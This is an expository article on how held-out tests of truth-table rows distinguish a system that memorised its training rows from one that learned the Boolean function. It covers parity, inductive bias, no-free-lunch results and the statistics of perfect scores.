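# Held-out tests for learned Boolean functions: telling memorisation from learning the function

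## Boolean functions, truth tables and two ways to get the answers right

A Boolean function is a rule that takes a fixed number of yes/no inputs and gives one yes/no answer. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a function of n inputs turns a string of n bits into a single bit. Examples in O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* include the function a circuit should compute, a test of whether a network of points and lines is connected, and the voting rule for an election with two candidates.

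Boolean functions are also a convenient test bed for machine learning, the building of systems that learn a task from examples rather than from written instructions. A small Boolean function can be written out in full on one page, so an experimenter can check a trained system's answer to every possible input, which is impossible with photographs or prose. This helps experimenters find out whether a system that gives the right answers has stored the examples it received or used them to work out answers that nobody supplied. They usually tell the two apart with a held-out test, in which they keep some inputs back during training and score the system on those.

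### The truth table

A function's truth table lists every input pattern with its answer, one pattern per row. Two inputs make four patterns. The table below gives the answers for AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| First input | Second input | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
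| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs. It is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even, so 0111 has parity 1 and 0110 has parity 0. Majority is 1 when more than half of the inputs are ones. On three inputs, it is 1 for 011, 101, 110 and 111. On four inputs, a two-two tie gives 0.

Some of the literature labels the two values differently, which doesn't change the function. O'Donnell mostly uses −1 and 1, recoding 0 as 1 and 1 as −1. Parity then becomes the product of the inputs, because each 1 in the original pattern contributes a factor of −1, and the product is −1 when the number of such factors is odd.

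Each additional input doubles the number of rows, since every old pattern can now occur with a 0 or a 1 for the new input. So n inputs give 2^n rows. Specifying a function means filling in the answer column, and each of its 2^n cells can hold a 0 or a 1 regardless of the others. That makes 2^(2^n) possible functions, and adding one input squares this number.

| Inputs (n) | Rows (2^n) | Possible functions (2^(2^n)) |
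|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 7 | 128 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

The sixteen functions of two inputs are easy to list by hand. They include AND, OR, XOR, the function that copies its first input, and the function that is always 0. With seven inputs there are too many functions to list, although each function's truth table has only 128 rows. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, used the seven-input case as a model system to study neural networks, which are trainable programs built from many simple connected units. The small table kept their calculations tractable, and they could vary the task's complexity by choosing a different function.

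### Distance between patterns and between functions

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of places in which they differ. The patterns 0110 and 0101 differ in their last two places, so their distance is 2. Any four-bit pattern has four others at distance 1, six at distance 2, four at distance 3 and one at distance 4.

Parity is unusual in that patterns at distance 1 always have opposite answers. Changing one input adds or removes a single 1, which switches the number of 1s between odd and even. For three-input majority, only six of the twelve pairs of patterns at distance 1 have different answers.

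The same idea measures how far apart two functions are. O'Donnell defines the relative Hamming distance between them as the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. For example, three-input majority and the function that copies its first input disagree on two of the eight input patterns, 011 (where majority is 1 and the first input is 0) and 100 (where majority is 0 and the first input is 1). Their distance is one quarter, so a system that only copied its first input would get 75% of the majority table right.

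### Training and scoring

In machine learning, a row of the truth table serves as an example. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the input values "features" and the answer the "label"; together they make a labelled example. Training a neural network means giving it labelled examples and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to bring its predictions closer to the labels. The network usually goes through the same examples many times. Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct, and training accuracy is the accuracy on the examples used in training.

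Training accuracy measures how well a system reproduces the examples it was trained on. To measure how well it handles other examples, practitioners set some data aside. *Datasets*, a page in Google's introductory course, recommends dividing the data into three sets. The model trains on the training set. Developers use the validation set for a first check while they are still making choices, such as how large each adjustment of the parameters should be, and the test set to check the model once those choices look good. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, put much the same division into law. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data as data used to help tune its non-learnable parameters and its training process, and testing data as data used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on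 the market.

A learner's training rows are the rows of the truth table it receives with their answers. The experimenter withholds the held-out rows and uses them only for testing. A row that helps someone choose between two versions of a network serves as a validation row, even if the network never trained on it. A sixteen-row table hardly has room for all three kinds, and many experiments on Boolean functions use only training and held-out rows. Mingard and colleagues, for example, trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows of a seven-input function and tested them on the other 64.

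Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on rows not used for training. Whole-table accuracy is the share of correct answers on all rows, including the training rows. It equals one minus the relative Hamming distance between the system's outputs and the true function. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, state their results in terms of that distance, which they call "truth-table error".

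The arithmetic connecting the scores is simple. If the training rows make up a share s of the table, then

whole-table accuracy = s × training accuracy + (1 − s) × held-out accuracy.

When s is large, the training rows account for most of the sum, so a system can have high whole-table accuracy even if it does no better than chance on the rows it never received.

### Two learners on four-input parity

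Suppose an experimenter gives two learners the same twelve of the sixteen rows in the truth table for four-input parity, and withholds the rows for 0010, 0101, 1011 and 1100.

One way to get the answers right is to use a lookup table. It stores each pattern with its answer and returns that answer for a stored pattern. For any other pattern, it returns one of the two possible answers at random, with equal probability.

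The other learner looks for a rule by comparing rows. Among the twelve training rows there are sixteen pairs at Hamming distance 1, and in all sixteen the two answers differ. Those pairs cover all four input positions. For example, 0000 and 1000 differ only in the first input, 0000 and 0100 only in the second, 0001 and 0011 only in the third, and 0000 and 0001 only in the fourth. The learner adopts the rule that changing any single input reverses the answer. To answer a new pattern, it starts from the training row 0000, whose answer is 0, and reverses that answer once for every 1 in the pattern, which computes parity.

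Both learners score 100% on the twelve training rows, so only the four withheld rows can reveal a difference between them. The table shows one possible run, since the coin could land differently.

| Withheld pattern | Parity | Lookup table with coin | Rule-finding learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this run the lookup table has a held-out accuracy of 50%, which is also its average over many runs. It has learned nothing about parity beyond the rows it stored, but its whole-table accuracy is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, which on its own could suggest that it had nearly learned the function. The rule-finding learner scores 100% on every measure. However, four held-out rows are a weak test, because guessing by coin flip gets all four right one time in sixteen.

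*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, draws the same contrast with addition modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. (Parity is the corresponding sum modulo 2.) There are 25 pairs of numbers, and both learners fit the three they receive. For 2 + 4, the lookup table has no entry, while the learner with the rule gives 1. The example assumes that the second learner arrives at addition, but the three pairs do not guarantee this, because about 2.4 × 10^15 complete tables agree with them. The reason a learner settles on one of these tables rather than another is a large part of what makes its answers on new inputs informative.

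Memorisation means answering the training rows correctly but scoring no better than a baseline on the other rows. The baseline is the score of some simple rule, here flipping a coin. Functional learning means using the training rows to answer the other rows correctly.

Whether a system has memorised its examples or learned the function depends on how it uses them when a new pattern arrives, not on whether it keeps a copy. TabPFN, a neural network for classifying the entries of data tables, stores its examples and may still go beyond them. Its developers trained it in advance on many synthetic tables. When a user supplies new training rows, its parameters stay fixed, and it consults those rows each time it makes a prediction. McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, notes that "fitting" the system merely stores the training data, but McCarter's results for the second version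 suggest that it approximately learns parity.

### Three claims

A system can get correct answers in more ways than these two. A lookup table containing all sixteen rows of four-input parity is correct on every row without inferring anything. A program with a hand-written parity rule is also correct on every row, including any that an experimenter withholds, but not because of the training rows. Two systems that both learned parity from twelve rows may compute it differently, even though their outputs are identical on every row. One might count the ones and check whether the total is odd, while the other might start with the answer for 0000 and reverse it once for each 1 in the input.

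We can know exactly how a system computes its answers without knowing that the answers are right. Ghoukasian and Kratsios's training method infers a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from part of a truth table, then converts the circuit into a neural network that computes the same function. This conversion is guaranteed to be exact. A separate theorem bounds the truth-table error under further conditions on the function and the data. If those conditions fail, the network still matches its circuit, but the circuit may be wrong about many rows.

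A report on a learned Boolean function may therefore make any of three claims, each with its own burden of evidence:

- The claim about the map is that the system's outputs are right, on the whole table or on a stated part of it.
- The claim about the learner is that it used its training rows to infer answers it did not receive.
- The claim about the algorithm is that the system's internals carry out a particular rule, such as counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd.

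## Why answers on unseen inputs are evidence of learning

Held-out tests mainly provide evidence for or against the claim about the learner. The argument for this starts with the number of Boolean functions that fit the training rows.

### Counting the functions that still fit

Each training row fixes one cell of the answer column. After m different rows, 2^n − m cells remain free, and each can hold a 0 or a 1, so 2^(2^n − m) functions still agree with the training rows. In the parity example, twelve rows of a sixteen-row table leave 2^4 = 16 functions, including parity. Eight of the sixteen give 1 for the withheld pattern 0010 and eight give 0. The other three withheld patterns split just as evenly.

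The training rows alone therefore give no reason to prefer either answer. Suppose a learner gives four answers for the withheld rows. Of the sixteen functions that fit the training rows, one agrees with all four answers, four agree with three, six with two, four with one and one with none, so the average is two correct answers. The lookup table can't beat this average because it has only the stored rows. If another learner trained on the same rows consistently gets withheld answers right, something besides those rows must make it favour some of the sixteen functions over others, and the functions it favours must be close to the true one.

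This is usually called inductive bias. According to a survey by Gordon and desJardins, Mitchell used the word "bias" in 1980 for anything, apart from agreement with the examples, that leads a learner to pick one general rule rather than another. Bias in this sense is not a fault. The rule-finding learner's bias was the assumption that if changing an input reverses the answer in a few pairs of rows, it does so everywhere. That is true of parity, so the learner got the withheld rows right.

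A system can still score well on withheld rows without having learned the function. The withheld answers may have reached it, for instance through its designer, as in the program with a hand-written parity rule. One way to catch this is to retrain the system with every answer reversed. A real learner should then reverse its answers on the withheld rows too, while the hard-wired program would still compute parity. A system could also get four withheld rows right by luck, but coin flips get 64 rows right only about one time in 1.8 × 10^19. And if a function gives the same output on most rows, a trivial rule can do well. Four-input AND is 0 on fifteen of its sixteen rows, so a system that always answers 0 will usually score 100% on a few withheld rows.

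### Narrowing the choice

In *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, Denker and Wittner (1988) used the count to derive a limit on what neural networks can do. They imagined a very large number of copies of one network, each with different parameters, and sorted the copies into bins according to the Boolean function each one computes. Each training row removes the copies that get it wrong. If the network can compute every function of n inputs, there are 2^(2^n) bins, and each new row empties half of those that remain. A single bin is left only when the training rows cover the whole table, and by then no unseen inputs remain. They concluded that a truly general network cannot generalise in any meaningful way.

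If the network's design permits only 2^S functions, with S smaller than 2^n, then as few as S rows can be enough to identify the function. Suppose a learner with four inputs can compute only the parity of some subset of them, or the reverse of such a parity. The sixteen subsets give 32 functions, or 2^5, and five rows are enough to tell them apart. Row 0000 shows whether the answers are reversed, and rows 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 each show whether one input is in the subset. The learner can then fill in the other eleven rows, and all eleven will be right if the target is one of these 32 functions.

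The same learner does badly on four-input majority because its bias no longer suits the target. All five training rows now have the answer 0, so it picks the function that is always 0. This is correct for the six withheld patterns with two ones and wrong for the five with three or four ones, a held-out accuracy of 55%. The choice of training rows matters too. Even when the target is a parity, the learner cannot tell from the eight rows that begin with 0 whether the first input affects the answer.

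The argument against fully general networks is incomplete because it considers only which functions a network can compute, not how likely the network is to end up computing each one. A network that can compute every function may still land on some far more often than others, so it has a preference even though its design rules nothing out. Inductive bias can therefore be a restriction on the available functions or a preference among them, and for large modern networks the preference matters more.

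Denker and Wittner presented their argument as a simplified version of one in a longer paper, *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization* (Denker, Schwartz and colleagues, 1987). Denker, Schwartz and colleagues defined memorisation, generalisation and rule extraction separately, to be precise about what networks had achieved. They also proposed a way to measure the information content of a learning task and how efficiently a network extracts information from its data.

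Denker and colleagues argued that when a network has more resources than a task requires, many solutions are possible, and learning does not lead to the symmetric, low-order, local ones that people seem to prefer. Under the learning procedures they discussed, such a "human" solution was usually not even stable against small disturbances. A designer who wanted a particular symmetry could build in a preference for it. A high held-out score is therefore evidence that the learner's bias suits the target, but the learner may not have reached its answers the way a person would.

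Whether a function counts as simple also depends on how the experimenter encodes the inputs. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* gives an example in which three inputs x, y and z are replaced with a, the parity of all three, b, the XOR of x and y, and c, the XOR of y and z. Each old pattern corresponds to exactly one new pattern, so no information is lost. The parity of x, y and z needs a big decision tree in the old encoding but is just a in the new one, while the old input y becomes the parity of a, b and c. A learner that prefers functions of a single input would therefore find the parity of x, y and z easy in the new encoding and hard in the old one.

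### No free lunch

Every bias that helps with some targets must hurt with others, and for Boolean functions the gains and losses cancel exactly. The no-free-lunch theorems establish this, and David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first versions for learning from examples in the 1990s.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has three yes/no attributes (temperature, colour and smell), which makes eight kinds of bowl, and the learner must predict whether a bowl is tasty. It has tried six of the eight kinds and none was tasty. The remaining kinds are 110 and 111. Writing 1 for tasty, suppose the learner predicts 0 for the first and 1 for the second. There are four ways to complete the table:

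| True answers for 110 and 111 | Learner's answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The average error is 1/2. A learner with different predictions would get the same four error rates in a different order. This is true whether the first six bowls are good or bad, so the average over all 256 functions of three inputs is 1/2 for every possible learner.

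Franco (2001), in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions related to their implementation*, proves that any learning method has an error of one half on an unseen row, averaged over all Boolean functions of n inputs. The proof pairs functions that agree on every row but one. If a learner is trained on the rows they share, the training data are identical for both functions, so it gives the same answer on the last row, which is right for one function and wrong for the other. All the functions of n inputs fall into such pairs, so the average over all of them is also one half.

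Franco also checked the average by experiment, training a network with seven hidden units on each of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. Franco used half of each truth table for training, a quarter for validation, and the last quarter to measure held-out accuracy. Franco then sorted the functions by a simple measure of complexity, the share of input pairs differing in one bit that have different outputs. This share is 0 for a constant function and 1 for parity.

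| Complexity | Number of functions | Average held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 96 | 0.88 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 424 | 0.83 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 8,416 | 0.65 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 13,568 | 0.55 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34,092 | 0.46 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8,416 | 0.41 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 424 | 0.40 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 96 | 0.35 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| All functions | 65,536 | 0.50 |

The scores below 0.50 are the interesting ones. A lookup table with a coin would average 0.50 in every row, so a network that averages 0.35 is doing something other than storing rows and guessing. It seems to expect similar patterns to have similar answers, which is a good bet near the top of the table and a bad one near the bottom. The four withheld rows of the parity example show how bad it can get. A learner that copies the answer of the nearest training row gets all four wrong, because every pattern at distance 1 has the opposite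 parity. (The two functions in the last band are parity and its reverse. An average over only two functions, each with four test rows, can't carry much weight.)

In the experiments with eight inputs, accuracy had stayed above 0.5 for all the functions tried, so Franco also predicted from the theorem that the networks must do worse than chance on others. Franco built some such functions by dividing the table into regions, with parity in some and the reverse of parity in others. Networks with 1 to 45 hidden units scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on these functions.

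Researchers disagree more about what the theorems mean for choosing a learner. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of targets it will meet, and that nobody can formally justify a learner without an assumption about that distribution. Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, which compares several learners by repeatedly withholding part of the training data and picks the one with the lowest error on the withheld part. Anti-cross-validation picks the one with the highest error, yet across all possible targets it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Wolpert does not claim that all targets are equally likely in the real world, but argues that denying this does not help, because the denial leaves open which unequal distribution is right, and some of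 them favour anti-cross-validation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this argument puts the burden of proof on defenders of ordinary methods by giving every function equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones. They do accept that any learner working from data alone fails on some target where another learner succeeds, a weaker claim that doesn't need equal weights. But they point out that many standard methods also take a model as input, which states what kinds of function the user is prepared to consider. We can use learning theory to work out how well such a method does relative to its model. For example, with the learner that allowed only parities, if the target is a parity, keeping the functions that fit the training rows is provably better than keeping the ones that don't.

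This reply seems right as a defence of the methods, although it leaves the user to justify the model. The disagreement doesn't affect how to interpret a held-out score, because both sides accept that a learner working from data alone needs a bias and that no bias suits every target. Scoring every withheld row of a truth table shows whether this learner's bias suited this target, without any assumption about how common such targets are. An experimenter does need such an assumption to expect the same learner to do as well on a different function.

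### A bias towards simple functions

Mingard and colleagues' experiment with seven-input functions addresses the gap in Denker and Wittner's argument. The network in the experiment had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute any of the 2^128 functions of seven inputs. If it generalised, the reason had to be a bias towards some functions over others.

Mingard and colleagues measured this preference by setting the network's parameters at random 100 million times, without training, and counting how often it computed each function. They estimated each function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its column of 128 answers. Simple functions came up much more often than complex ones.

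In networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, the researchers could also weaken the preference for simple functions by spreading the random parameters more widely. A standard deviation of 1 gave a strong preference and a standard deviation of 8 a weaker one. Earlier work had found the preference but could not vary it much, so some other property of the network might have explained its good results.

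For each target, Mingard and colleagues trained both versions from 1,000 random starting points until they got all 64 training rows right, then tested them on the other 64 rows. They compared the results with those of an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random from all the functions that fit the training rows. There are 2^64 such functions, about 1.8 × 10^19. Only about 83 million of them, roughly one in 220 billion, match the target on at least 58 of the 64 held-out rows. As expected, the unbiased learner performed at chance.

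On simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer held-out errors than the weakly biased one. As the targets became more complex, the strongly biased network's errors increased and its advantage shrank, and on very complex targets both networks did poorly. The function the strongly biased network found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually found functions more complex than the target.

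A weaker preference for simple functions does so much damage because complex functions, though individually rare, are enormously numerous. Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only about 3 × 10^−39, so such a simple function appears only about three times in 10^14 random draws. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In the strongly biased network, it also roughly halves the probability of each one, so simple and complex functions have similar total shares of the probability. With the weaker bias, complex functions together hold most of the probability, and training could not overcome this.

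Changing the spread of the starting parameters might affect the course of training as well as the initial preference. Mingard and colleagues therefore checked whether the preference alone could predict where training would end up. Averaged over training sets of m rows, their approximation is

probability of ending at function f ∝ P(f) × (1 − e(f))^m,

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce f, and e(f) is the share of the whole table that f gets wrong. The first factor belongs to the network and the second to the data. After they grouped functions by complexity and made some further approximations, the formula reproduced the main trends in the trained networks, for both strengths of bias and for several targets and training-set sizes. That makes it much more likely that the preference explains the difference in scores.

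In a further experiment with 100 training rows, they also discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. When this limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training rows. All of them did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed because it seldom chose the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

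A standard result from learning theory accounts for the unbiased learner's trouble. If a learner fits m randomly drawn examples perfectly with a function from a set of H candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on further random draws, which may include rows it has already seen, is at most

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 examples and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 8.5% if the candidates are the 256 parities of subsets of seven inputs and their negations. If the candidates are all 2^128 functions of seven inputs, the formula gives a bound of 92%, which is useless because random guessing has an expected error of 50%.

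A network that fits its training rows but scores 50% on the others has not learned the function, but the failure may not be due to a defect specific to that network. The function may be so complex that the other available learners would fail too, and most four-input functions in Franco's experiment were that complex. A sensible control is to train the same network on a simple function with the same number of inputs and training rows. If it succeeds, the original failure has more to do with a mismatch between the function and the network's inductive bias than with a fault in the training.

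### Memorising and generalising at once

In the parity example, one learner only stored its rows and the other only used its rule. Real systems can do both, which raises the question of whether a held-out test can still distinguish memorisation from use of a rule.

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that good generalisation sometimes requires memorisation. The argument concerns data such as photographs, where a class like "bird" contains many subgroups, most of them rare, and some appear only once in the training data. The training data doesn't show whether such an example is an outlier that will never recur or the only representative of a subgroup that will appear again in the test. Ignoring it is a mistake in the second case, so the best policy is to memorise both kinds. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types whose frequencies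 are inversely proportional to their rank. About 17% of the examples appear once, and a learner that does not fit them well does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner.

Feldman defines memorising a label more narrowly than storing a row. A learner has memorised a label if it is much more likely to get that example right after training on the full set than after training on everything except that example. For the lookup table that guesses unseen answers with a coin, the difference in probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on every training row. For the rule-finding learner it is 0, because it still finds parity from any eleven of its twelve rows. Averaged over training sets, this difference equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. The gap therefore measures how much the learner depends on having been given each answer, and the held-out score is one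 of the two numbers needed to calculate it.

In Feldman's account, much of the benefit of memorising comes from test examples that repeat or closely resemble training examples. This benefit is smaller in a truth table because each pattern occurs only once, so a stored answer can help on a held-out row only if the learner applies it to a different pattern. The nearest-row learner does this, and it may do well on a function where neighbouring patterns mostly have the same output.

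Training data with wrong answers makes it easy to see that a network can memorise examples and learn the function at the same time, since it can reproduce a random wrong answer only by memorising it. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes networks trained on half of the data for an arithmetic task, with 35% of the training answers corrupted. Sufficiently large networks reproduced the corrupted answers and still got nearly all the test examples right. When the experimenters added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the networks gave the true answers even for corrupted training examples, so they scored higher on the test data than on the training data. With or without weight decay, the held-out score correctly showed that the network had learned the arithmetic. It didn't measure how much the network had also memorised, which had to be checked against the corrupted training examples.

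A low test score is harder to interpret when some of the training answers are wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. At 80%, the networks did poorly on clean test data. But each hidden unit's parameters followed a wave-like pattern, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The networks had learned the rule for modular addition, but the parts that memorised the wrong answers had kept it from showing in the test results.

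A held-out score well above the baseline therefore rules out pure memorisation. A network that scores at the baseline may still contain some trace of the rule, but its outputs do not follow the rule on new inputs, which is enough to reject the claim that it computes the function on those rows. A baseline score is less likely to hide such a trace in an ordinary truth-table experiment, where the network has no false training answers to fit. The possibility remains, since Liu and Lu found that their filter improved test accuracy even for networks trained on clean data.

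## How much a small truth table can prove

XOR's truth table has four rows, so the smallest held-out test withholds one and trains the learner on the other three. If the withheld row is 11, the learner sees that 00 gives 0 and that 01 and 10 give 1. Both XOR and OR fit these rows. They differ only on 11, where XOR is 0 and OR is 1, so the training data cannot determine which is correct. A learner that prefers simple functions may well pick OR, because a single unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can compute OR but not XOR. If a different row is withheld, a different function fits the remaining three as well as XOR does. Without 00, for example, that function is NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

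Damper (1998), in *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem*, argues that we can learn nothing from failures of this kind about learning in general or about backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. He was replying to Clark and Thornton, who disagreed. Damper seems right about a single withheld row, since a learner that picks OR fits all three rows it was given. Repeated failures are more informative. Damper accepts that different learning algorithms fail in different patterns, and such a pattern is evidence about a learner's bias, as Franco's scores below 0.50 were.

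Training on all four rows removes the ambiguity about which function is the target, but leaves no held-out rows for testing the learner. A score of 100% then supports the claim that the learned map is correct, but not that the learner did more than memorise the rows, because a lookup table would get the same score.

### Demonstrations on complete tables

Researchers have trained on complete tables since the 1980s, usually for good reasons. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) tested backpropagation on XOR, and one of their networks solved it after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Another learned four-input parity after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns. They wanted to know whether the method would find a solution or get stuck at a point from which small adjustments no longer helped. In hundreds of attempts at XOR, it got stuck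 twice. They also found that the number of active hidden units in the parity network equalled the number of zeros in the input. Examining these units, rather than the score, gave them evidence about the network's algorithm.

XOR became a standard test of how fast a network could learn. In *XOR*, an entry in a collection of benchmarks, Fahlman called it the most popular learning benchmark in the literature of the time. Researchers generally trained a network until all four answers were correct and compared how many passes through the table this took. The reported averages for one small network ranged from about 24 passes with Fahlman's method to about 539 with standard backpropagation.

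Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, did the same for parity on two to eight inputs. They trained each network on all 2^n rows until every output was within 0.1 of the right answer. The average training time grew roughly as 4^n, from about 95 pattern presentations with two inputs to 1,200 with four and roughly 500,000 with eight. They named generalisation as another way to measure how networks cope with larger tasks, but chose to measure training time. Every completed run reached 100% accuracy because they stopped training only at that point, so we can't learn anything about inference from the accuracy.

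The practice continues in research on unusual hardware. In *A CMOS+X Spiking Neuron with On-Chip Machine Learning*, Louis, Abramson and colleagues (2025) simulated a circuit whose artificial neurons each combine a transistor with a magnetic device. They presented all four XOR patterns in every training cycle. A pulse 2.0 nanoseconds after a reference signal stood for 0, and a pulse after 2.5 nanoseconds stood for 1. By the 22nd cycle the largest timing error was about 0.1 nanoseconds, and they concluded that the network had "successfully learned the XOR function". This is true if learning means that training produced the right table, but the circuit was never tested on a pattern left out of training.

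*Machine Learning Without a Processor* (2023) describes an electronic circuit that went through several other truth tables during training before settling on XOR after about five seconds. Errors that depended on the combination of both inputs disappeared last. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) uses the complete multiplication table for two-bit numbers, which has sixteen rows with four output bits each. For the 64-row table of three-bit numbers, training succeeded with three hidden layers of twelve units but not with two. That result concerns which networks can fit the table, so training on every row is appropriate.

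In *Neuromorphic computing with optomechanical oscillators*, Gaspari, Avriller and colleagues (2026) simulated five coupled oscillators and trained them on twenty points, the four XOR patterns and sixteen slightly shifted copies. The copies made the network more tolerant of noise but did not require it to infer a missing row, because each copy has the same answer as the pattern beside it. Out of slightly more than 100 runs with different random starting values, only four brought the error below the chosen threshold, and the paper presented the two best. The researchers claimed that the network was expressive enough to reproduce XOR, meaning that some setting of its parameters does so. One successful run is enough to prove this, so selecting the best runs did not weaken the claim.

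A test can also vary the training conditions instead of withholding rows. Baxter (2025), in *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper first published in 1992, says a network has learnt a function if it answers every input correctly after training on every input. Baxter used simulated evolution to find networks that could be taught any of the four functions of one input. The first networks worked only with the order of examples and the number of training steps under which they had evolved. Baxter then varied these conditions during evolution and checked the best networks under all 7,680 combinations of starting state, order and timing. Four of five evolutionary runs produced a network that made no errors. One successful fit would not support the claim that a network can be taught any of the four functions under any of those conditions, but this result does,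 although the network still only has to reproduce answers it received in training.

In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) used XOR to check that their circuit simulator reproduced earlier results, then moved to tasks with enough data to withhold some for testing. One task was to sort radar signals into two classes. After training on 280 examples, the circuit correctly classified 69 of the 71 held-out examples.

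### The chance of a perfect score

Suppose an experimenter does withhold some rows of a truth table, and the learner gets all of them right. A learner that flips a fair coin for each withheld row gets all k of them right with probability 2^−k, hence the 1 in 16 for the four rows of the parity example. If the experimenter repeats the whole procedure r times, the chance of at least one perfect score is

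1 − (1 − 2^−k)^r.

| Withheld rows (k) | Perfect score in one run | At least one perfect score in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 72% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 47% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 4% |

A single run needs at least five withheld rows to bring the chance of a perfect score by guessing below 5%, and seven to bring it below 1%. An experimenter who makes 20 runs and reports the best one needs nine rows to stay below 5%. Selecting the best two of 100 runs does not harm Gaspari and colleagues' claim, but it would invalidate a test with four withheld rows, because 100 learners guessing at random would produce at least two perfect scores 98.8% of the time.

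The passing mark can be below a perfect score, but the experimenter should set it before looking at the results. With eight withheld rows, someone guessing by coin flip has a 9/256 chance (3.5%) of making at most one mistake and a 37/256 chance (about 14%) of making at most two.

An experimenter also has to decide what to do with failed runs. Some of the XOR studies that Fahlman lists dropped them; one discarded two runs out of 25. Fahlman restarted 14 of 100 runs and included the wasted time in the average. Tesauro and Janssens averaged training rates instead of times, so that a stuck run counted as a rate of zero. A held-out test measures how a learner that has fitted its training rows handles the remaining rows, so an experimenter can reasonably set aside runs that never fitted their training rows, provided the report says how many there were. Setting aside runs because of their held-out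 scores would bias the result, as reporting only the best run does.

### How many errors a perfect score can hide

Five correct answers on new rows can rule out coin flips, but they are poor evidence that a learner has the whole function. A learner that is right on 80% of new rows gets five in a row right about a third of the time. We need a different calculation to judge how much error a perfect score allows.

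If a learner's error rate is p, it gets k randomly chosen test rows right with probability (1 − p)^k. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For large k this is close to 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has seen no case of a complication in n operations, where n is greater than 30, should still allow for a risk of up to 3/n.

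| Random test rows, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Five correct answers therefore make coin-flipping unlikely but are compatible with an error rate of 45%. A longer formula gives the limit for a test with some mistakes. If the 71 radar signals in Pandey and colleagues' test are a random sample of the signals the circuit might receive, two errors are compatible with an error rate of up to about 8.6%.

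These limits assume an endless supply of possible test cases. A truth table has a fixed number of rows, and an experimenter who tests some of them without repeats learns slightly more. Take an eight-input function with 256 rows, of which the learner trained on 128. The experimenter picks 30 of the 128 withheld rows at random, and the learner gets them all right. If w of the 128 withheld answers are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

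(98/128) × (97/127) × (96/126) × …, with w factors.

The first factor is the chance that a particular wrong row is among the 98 untested ones. Each later factor is the same chance for the next wrong row, given that the earlier ones are untested. The product is 6.2% for ten wrong rows and 4.6% for eleven. So at the 95% level, 30 correct answers are still consistent with up to ten wrong rows, or 7.8% of the withheld part of the table. The formula for an unlimited supply of rows would give a limit of twelve.

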